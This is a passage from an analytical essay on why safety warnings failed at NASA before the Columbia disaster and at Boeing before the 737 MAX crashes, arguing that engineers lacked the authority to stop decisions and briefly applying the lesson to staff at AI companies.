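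Rocha's team thought the cancellation was a response to its own request, although it was partly a response to earlier ones. One of the team's leaders had heard that NASA would ask for photographs only if there was a "mandatory need." The engineers could not show such a need without knowing how bad the damage was, and they wanted the photographs to find that out. Rocha drafted an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned NASA's posters telling staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. The next day he declined an offer from a colleague in mission operations to pursue the request another way.

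When the team presented its analysis on 24 January, so many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The team had used a model that researchers had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches, and this piece was about 400 times that size. The team concluded that the analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain this was. The 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at Ham's meeting, where nobody asked a technical question.

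Photographs might have saved the crew. At the board's request, NASA worked out that it could have prepared another shuttle, *Atlantis*, for launch by 10 February, while *Columbia*'s crew could have survived in orbit until the 15th. The board thought a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had found within the first week that the damage could be catastrophic.

### Safety staff who depended on the programme

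NASA also had full-time safety staff, who attended the meetings about the foam, but the board describes them as "present but passive." It found that the safety organisations supporting the shuttle relied largely on the shuttle programme for their money, which "hampers their status as independent advisors." Programme managers decided how much safety work to buy from the space centres. One official represented his space centre, the programme and headquarters in safety reviews, so he had to assess his own work.

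After the *Challenger* disaster, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. In 1990, government auditors warned that safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the activities they oversaw, and NASA did not change that either.

O'Connor, who had resigned over the move to Houston, returned in 2002 as NASA's most senior safety official. Late that year he asked for an assessment of the hazard from falling foam. But when a colleague called him during *Columbia*'s flight about possible photographs, he said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. He had once resigned over a safety question, so he was probably not indifferent. His office set policy and gave advice but did not run the safety work. Still, nothing in the board's account suggests he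 lacked the power to ask for a photograph.

### Boeing's certification staff

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not regain control. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) gives the fullest account of how this design entered service, although the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it and Republicans did not endorse it.

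The House committee listed production pressures first among the five themes of its investigation, according to Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*. Airbus had announced a more fuel-efficient competitor in late 2010, and Boeing wanted to match it quickly. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training, so its managers had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

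The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking of a new airliner on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays and manages them. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing's authorised staff, obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Claims Journal (2020) reports that after the crashes, in June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on such staff.

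Some employees raised concerns. In 2015 one of the authorised staff asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and Boeing kept the design. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the plane, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired that summer, before the first crash. His warning was about manufacturing, so heeding it would not have corrected the software. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee found that Boeing inadequately addressed or dismissed internal concerns about MCAS.

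In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing staff authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

### What managers and employees told the 2024 panel

Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety management in 2020. According to the Office of Senator Cantwell, the 24 panel members spent a year on it, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews and meetings. The panel included people from the FAA, airlines, unions and other aerospace companies.

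In a February 2024 report to the FAA, an aviation safety panel described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. The people it interviewed, including staff who did certification work, questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Yet Dave Calhoun, then chief executive, had urged all employees "to use their voices to speak up," according to ABC17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

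As at NASA, senior managers gave a more favourable account than their staff did. A manager who hears few complaints may sincerely conclude that staff feel free to complain. However, the panel was describing Boeing several years after the crashes, so its findings are poor evidence of how staff felt while they were certifying the 737 MAX, and the 2016 survey is better evidence.

### The merger with McDonnell Douglas

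A popular explanation for Boeing's troubles is that its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, a rival with a reputation for watching costs, brought in executives who taught a company of engineers to put shareholders first. The House committee's history of Boeing has a section on the merger called "Merging Companies – Changing Cultures." Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture to make Boeing run more like a business than a great engineering firm.

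Stonecipher's remark shows what he intended, but not that the merger caused the crashes, which came more than 20 years later. Phil Condit, the chief executive who agreed to the merger and then moved the headquarters away from Boeing's engineers in Seattle, was himself a Boeing engineer. Dennis Muilenburg, who was in charge when the 737 MAX entered service, had joined Boeing as an intern in 1985. Competition from Airbus and the FAA's growing reliance on manufacturers' staff would have affected Boeing even without the merger. The merger may have made managers respond less carefully to those pressures, but this can't be tested because there is no way to observe how Boeing would have acted without it.

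### Which staff responses the records support

The table sorts the evidence by how staff responded to the new priorities.

| Response | NASA before *Columbia* | Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving | Documented: O'Connor's resignation, and large losses through buyouts and cuts | Documented for a few people, such as Pierson |
| Working less | Conjecture | Conjecture |
| Objecting | Documented: Garcia's letter and the requests for photographs | Documented: the sensor question and Pierson's warning |
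| Different recruits | Documented loss of experience, but no evidence of weaker commitment | Conjecture, and mostly about executives |

NASA's records contain good evidence that the engineers closest to the problem, at least, had not reduced their effort. Managers had decided that analysis of the foam could wait until after a holiday weekend, but Boeing engineers working on the shuttle worked on it over the weekend anyway. Others ran landing simulations after hours in case the damage had reached the wheels. The badly maintained camera lens may not reflect a loss of motivation, because the board attributes the decline of the tracking cameras to cuts in their budget and staff.

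Staffing contributed. Boeing had just moved the impact analysis from California to Houston, and NASA had predicted the move would increase risk because few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before. Nobody asked for help from the California team, who might have warned against using the model on such a large piece of foam.

### The case that authority matters more than motivation

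If committed people were already there, worked hard and objected, hiring more of them might have changed nothing. Ham's team controlled the decision and had a timetable to keep, while the engineers could only make requests. In the theory of dissent, staff restrain a manager by withholding effort, but the engineers could not slow Ham down this way because *Columbia*'s return did not depend on their help. Warwick reported that Hal Gehman, who chaired the board, identified the organisational cause as the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances."

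The history of the shuttle supports this view. NASA changed its leaders and lost many of its staff in the 17 years between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Yet both times it had grown used to a known fault before launch, and managers overrode worried engineers before the disaster. Each time, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that NASA's problems "cannot be solved simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel." It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost, that alone could waive technical requirements.

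The board drew on organisations that already separated safety decisions from deadlines. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Launches involving the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These records suggest that the separation helps, but the Air Force may also have chosen more reliable rockets or spent more on them.

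A warning prevents an accident only if somebody notices the fault, objects, and has the objection upheld. If these steps are independent, the chance that all three happen is the product of their separate chances. Authority could therefore matter a great deal, because if objections are rarely upheld, few warnings will prevent accidents, even when staff reliably notice faults and object.

| | Notices | Objects | Objection succeeds | Overall |
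| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committed staff, little authority | 90% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Perfect staff, little authority | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Committed staff, real authority | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Indifferent staff, real authority | 30% | 30% | 80% | 7% |

An employer in the first row gains very little from hiring better recruits and a great deal from giving its existing staff more power. The steps are not fully independent, because people are more likely to object when they expect to succeed, and this probably strengthens the case for giving staff authority. Rocha turned down the second route to getting a photograph because he expected managers to refuse again. Members of his team told the board they feared ridicule if they pressed their doubts.

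### Powers that nobody uses

Formal authority achieves little if the people who hold it don't look for faults or are unwilling to act on them. The Boeing staff who knew about the simulator result acted for the FAA and had a recognised channel to it. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but nobody did so in *Columbia*'s case.

Boeing's experience after the crashes also suggests that new structures are not enough to build a safety culture. It set up a formal safety management system and reorganised repeatedly, but The Air Current reports that the panel found serious problems with these efforts. Koenig (2024) reports that constant changes to training and procedures confused employees. In a statement on the panel's report, the Senate Commerce Committee called for safety systems that exist "not in name – but in reality." The panel made 53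 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA accepted them all, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

A defender of the structural view can answer that these powers were weak or unsafe to use. Boeing managed and paid the people who were supposed to act for the FAA, and many of them feared the consequences of reporting that they had been pressured, so their silence does not show that they were indifferent. Neither disaster provides a fair test, which would need to compare people who cared about safety with people who did not, all with secure jobs, their own budget and a clear right to stop a launch.

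The Navy programme comes closer, but both explanations apply to it. Its technical staff have real authority, and its leaders also ask for minority opinions and examine a decision more closely when everyone agrees. The programme had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of *Challenger* by 2003. Nobody can tell from its record how well the authority would work without these efforts to make people use it.

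On balance, the *Columbia* evidence suggests that safety checks failed because engineers lacked authority, since the records show motivated engineers asking for the right thing and managers turning them down. The Boeing evidence is less clear, because some staff objected without success, but others had information that the regulator needed and apparently did not pass it on. NASA's failure is more relevant to employees of AI companies, who have gained protected ways to report hazards but few powers to stop a release.

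### Why two disasters are weak evidence

Investigators studied NASA and Boeing because people had died. Suppose 100 organisations come under pressure to cut costs, managers in 90 of them overrule a serious warning, and five have an accident for unrelated reasons. Investigators would probably find an overruled warning in at least four of those five. Overruling the warning would look like the cause, although it was just as common in the organisations that had no accident.

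NASA flew 87 missions between its return to flight after *Challenger* and the loss of *Columbia*, for much of that time with the same dependent safety offices and the same habit of tolerating foam loss. The foam stands out now because it caused the accident, but NASA's managers also had many other dangers to consider. The board counted 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them.

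Investigators also look for documents, so they will tend to find failures of authority more easily than failures of motivation. An objection is usually recorded in an email, but there is no record when an engineer stops checking a reassuring result. A better study would compare organisations that had accidents after changing their priorities with similar ones that changed priorities without having accidents. The Navy programmes cannot serve as that comparison, because the board chose them for their success and describes the submarine safety programme as relatively immune to budget pressure.
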